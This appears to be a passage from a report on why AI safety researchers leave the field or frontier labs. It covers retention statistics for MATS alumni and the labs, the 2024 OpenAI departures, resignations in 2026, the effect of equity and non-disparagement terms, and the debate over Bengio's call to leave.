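People who left the field altogether are the least studied group. One respondent to the 2024 survey had become a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances, had found short grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that their work would make any difference. This is direct evidence, though from only one person, that insecure funding can push someone towards leaving. Many more people seem to think about leaving than actually leave, since 45% of those in Greenberg's survey had considered cutting back or quitting.

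### How to read MATS's 80%

In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year were "working on AI safety/security". This broad category covers people at labs, government institutes, nonprofits and start-ups that alumni founded, and MATS gave no minimum hours or contract length.

The figure describes where people were on one date, and the yearly rate of leaving depends on how long they had been out of the programme. If everyone began in AI safety and the same share left each year, then after t years

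yearly loss = 1 − 0.8^(1/t)

An 80% retention rate means an average loss of 10.6% a year if it is measured over two years, and 5.4% a year if it is measured over four.

Two years is probably closer. MATS's first cohort started in the winter of 2021–22, so its earliest alumni had been out for at most about three and a half years, and later cohorts were larger. But the calculation counts everyone outside the field as having left it, and some may never have found a safety job. If 5 in every 100 alumni never found one, then 80 of the 95 who did were still in the field, and the yearly loss over two years would be about 8%.

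The 80% also includes people with very insecure jobs, such as independent researchers. An alumnus on a third short grant counts as retained, as does one with a permanent job at Google DeepMind. The fellowship researcher found a similar share still in the field across the nine programmes, but used personal judgement rather than a formal definition to decide who worked in AI safety.

A more recent survey of MATS alumni, with 106 responses from the third quarter of 2025, is harder to use. Its cohort figures, added together, put about 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab. At least 76% must therefore have been counted in both groups, which makes sense only if MATS treated the labs as safety organisations. All 18 respondents from the newest cohort are listed as lab employees, which is hard to believe because they had only just finished the fellowship. MATS warns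 that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

### Retention at the labs

The venture firm SignalFire published retention figures for several AI companies in 2025, using its database of career profiles. It measured the share of new hires who were still at the company two years later. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above.

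| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

Anthropic's 80% is the same number as MATS's, but it measures retention by one employer and not by the field.

SignalFire also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, so some of the people who left OpenAI went on to do similar work at Anthropic.

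None of these figures separates safety staff from everyone else, and safety teams are too small to affect them much. Suppose 3.4% of OpenAI's new hires worked on safety, in line with Olson's rough headcount for the labs, and half of them left within two years while everyone else left at the usual 33%. The company would lose 33.6% of its new hires overall, a difference too small to notice in SignalFire's table.

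The figures also predate Meta's most expensive hiring drive and Anthropic's IPO, and most of Anthropic's current employees joined after SignalFire made its measurements.

Length of service is an unreliable measure of turnover at a fast-growing company. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wrote that three and a half years had made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. This could reflect growth rather than high turnover. If a company doubles in size every year, only about 9% of its staff will have been there for at least three and a half years, even if nobody leaves.

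### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

OpenAI in 2024 is the only case where someone estimated losses among safety staff separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of its staff working on long-term AI risks had left within months, reducing the group from about 30 to 16. The magazine named eight of them, including John Schulman, a co-founder, and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the Superalignment team. They left after Sutskever and Leike, whose dispute over computing power is described in the section on standing.

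Losing 14 of 30 people, or about 47%, in less than a year is far above the 18% a year that SignalFire's figure implies for OpenAI as a whole. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and in a group of 30, three or four people would change the percentage a lot. Even so, the gap is large enough that safety staff almost certainly left faster than their colleagues that year.

The departures from OpenAI are not enough to show what safety researchers usually do. They came only months after the failed attempt to remove Altman, and some of the people who left said openly that they had fallen out with the company's leaders. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with them about priorities for some time "until we reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2024).

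Many of those who left OpenAI stayed in AI safety. Leike, Schulman and Wu all went to Anthropic, although Schulman soon moved again, to the start-up Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in November and also joined Thinking Machines. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, left that autumn and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of AI companies. The field as a whole therefore lost far fewer people than OpenAI did.

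### The public exits of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". He was leaving partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned the same week. CNN (2026) quoted her as saying that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody had the tools to understand. Her complaint was specifically about advertising in ChatGPT based on what people had told the chatbot.

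That week OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job had been to help ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. Reorganisations like this can lead people to leave, but they aren't departures in themselves, since a company can move the staff to other teams.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention, though he wasn't a safety researcher. He had worked on how to train more capable models, at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic, which he joined in May 2026 and left after four months. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said that AI systems were getting better very quickly while nobody knew how to control them, or whether anyone would find out in time.

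*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the researcher's view that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had locked themselves into a race to get there first. By his account, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for safety reasons would find colleagues who shared those fears but were still building the technology they feared.

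New York Magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, reports that a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year convinced him to leave. He came away thinking that some people there no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time. He had assumed that society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

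Jeff Wu, as the magazine called him, had by then left Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He thought that OpenAI talked up the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic needed to believe that its competitors were irresponsible. In his view, both ways of thinking led to the same decision to keep building more powerful models. Kokotajlo described this as a kind of moral debt. A company gathers power now by speeding up a technology it considers dangerous, and promises to use that power for good later. It can put off keeping that promise for as long as it has a competitor.

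David Robinson's resignation was closer to a complaint about how people work. He had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the sprint from one launch to the next. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which guarantees some failures, and that these get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted labs to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't be able to cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it keeps improving its safety measures.

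The table groups these people's stated reasons under fear of the technology, distrust of the company, strain and pay. It includes five of the magazine's eight interviewees.

| Person | Employer | Role | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Led safeguards research | Fear, and a wish to write |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Researcher | Distrust, over advertising |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Capabilities researcher | Fear and distrust |
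| David Robinson | OpenAI | Led launch safety reports | Distrust, over the pace of launches |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Alignment researcher | Distrust |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | Distrust |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Led policy research | Wanted outside checks on labs |
| Pamela Mishkin | OpenAI | Led economics research | Concern about jobs and social upheaval |

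Nobody in the table gave pay as a reason for leaving, or their own exhaustion as the main reason. Robinson came closest to citing exhaustion, but he objected to the pace because it made the models less safe. Pay and strain may still matter. Someone who leaves for more stock has no reason to publish an essay about it, and someone who is burned out may lack the energy to write one or prefer to keep it private. The employees who reportedly quit the UK AI Security Institute because of psychological difficulties made no public statements when they left.

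Public attention is also a poor measure of how often people leave. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Sharma's had roughly one million in its first 48 hours and Leike's in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg suspects the difference was mainly timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. The series of resignations in which Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, presents Robinson's as the latest consists of a handful of people from companies with thousands of employees. Most of those employees were still optimistic about managing the technology when Axios wrote about the February exits.

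Coxon's critics thought he had revealed too little. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon wasn't a whistleblower, because he offered broad ideas and no private information about wrongdoing. That describes the post fairly, but it matters less for understanding why he left, since a person can lose confidence in a company's whole strategy without seeing anyone break a rule.

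### Three researchers who didn't choose to go

Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report on Robinson did not connect the two events.

These three count towards OpenAI's attrition, but they don't belong in a table of reasons for quitting, because including them with the resignations would overstate how many people left in protest. In 2024 OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers.

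Dismissals can influence the people who stay. A safety researcher who wants to discuss a worrying result with outside experts has to judge what the company will consider sensitive, and may decide it's safer not to ask them. But any company would enforce its confidentiality rules against someone who leaked trade secrets, and the public reports don't contain enough detail to tell whether what the three researchers did was closer to consulting experts or leaking secrets.

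### How equity can delay or silence a departure

Suppose a lab researcher who is thinking of leaving has $3.2 million in stock units that vest in equal quarterly installments over two years. Staying another quarter is worth $400,000, and the researcher faces the same choice again when that quarter ends. Someone who decided in January that the company was acting recklessly could easily still be there in December without having changed their mind.

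At Anthropic the average is larger, at about $16 million in unvested stock units per employee at the time of the IPO. Coxon left two months before the IPO. Many companies grant no shares until an employee has been there for a year, and if Anthropic did the same, he received none. The limits on selling shares ease in early 2027, and more people may resign then. It will be hard to tell how many of them had been waiting to leave over safety and how many had become rich enough to stop working.

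OpenAI's old exit terms went further, because they affected shares that people had already earned. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat, and he kept his shares. Employees who left before then without criticising the company may have had no complaints, or they may have kept quiet because they had signed.

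The labs' current rules differ, going by what they have said in public or what the press has reported:

- OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not take back vested equity, and it released former employees from non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had made the promise.
- Anthropic had used such agreements in some severance deals. In its safety policy of October 2024 it promised not to use them to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public, and to let people who had signed one disclose it.
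- Google DeepMind appears to have made no similar public promise. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its UK staff had contracts keeping them from joining a competitor for up to a year, on full pay. Such a clause delays a move to another lab but doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

A California law in force since January 2026 also forbids large AI developers to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, or to punish them for it. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so a capabilities researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It covers reports to officials and managers, but not posts on social media.

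Even without any agreement, a former employee who still owns a lot of the company's stock loses money if their criticism lowers the price. Ordinary confidentiality duties also continue after people leave, which may partly explain why public resignations tend to be about culture and strategy and rarely describe a particular experiment.

Leaving has drawbacks besides the financial ones. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying had been a way to cope with feeling powerless, because he could at least watch the company train the next model.

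### The dispute over staying

In an October 2026 open letter in Transformer, Yoshua Bengio called on people at frontier labs to leave if they truly prioritise safety. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Competition and shareholders constrain the chief executives, and he doesn't expect enough regulation to arrive in time. If he's right, a researcher who stays is helping with a project that no company is ready to carry out safely.

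He also thinks people inside the labs are badly placed to judge this, and gives himself as an example. He loved his research and wanted to continue it, so for years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution.

Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacks time and people. But LawZero also makes his request more practical, since Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month. That money may still not be enough for someone whose research needs a lot of computing power. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research used about $300 million of computing in three months.

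He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that lab employees have much more information and far greater resources for changing things. Many of them would also cite the race to build powerful AI. As Sean Goedecke, who writes about AI and software, summarises the reasoning, an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, and if somebody is going to build one anyway, a careful person may have a duty to try to do it first. The weak point is the assumption that somebody will build it anyway, because each lab that joins the race for this reason makes it more likely that the others will do the same. Bengio also rejects the claim that any of the labs is ready.

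A safety researcher can defend staying at Anthropic whether or not the company ought to be building its next model. If Anthropic is going to train the model with or without them, a better method for catching deceptive behaviour makes it less dangerous. This argument is weak when a replacement would do equally good work, because staying then achieves little. It is stronger for researchers with rare skills, whose departure could leave the model less safe.

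For a capabilities researcher, the same consideration favors leaving. If Coxon was easy to replace, his departure did little to slow Anthropic down, and if he was hard to replace, it slowed the company a little. Either way, the company didn't lose much safety work. Bengio's appeal is therefore most convincing for people in pre-training and least convincing for the best people on alignment teams, even though the latter are probably more likely to answer an appeal to those who put safety first.

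The two sides also disagree about how much influence employees have. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing, and then doing nothing. Robinson had a central part in 12 launches, but he and his colleagues rarely found time to think about fundamental changes. However, both men left, and employees who changed a decision are more likely to have stayed and may not be free to talk about it.

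Some safety researchers voice their concerns publicly while staying at their company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also do safety research there, backed much of Coxon's account, and Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Such openness would have been hard to imagine under OpenAI's exit terms of early 2024. Still, a junior researcher may feel less free to speak than the head of a team.

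Some people stay without expecting to influence anything. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even though they saw a decent chance of everything getting out of control. Bengio quoted this description because he wants to persuade such people that they have a choice. They may be easier to persuade than colleagues who believe they are changing the company from within, because they have already given up the main argument for working there.

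Leaving a lab also doesn't end a person's dependence on it. Brundage left OpenAI because he didn't want companies to judge their own work, and AVERI aims to let outsiders check companies' processes, evaluations and safeguards. Unless the law requires such audits, an auditor sees only what a lab agrees to show, and will probably see more if someone inside the lab argues for access.
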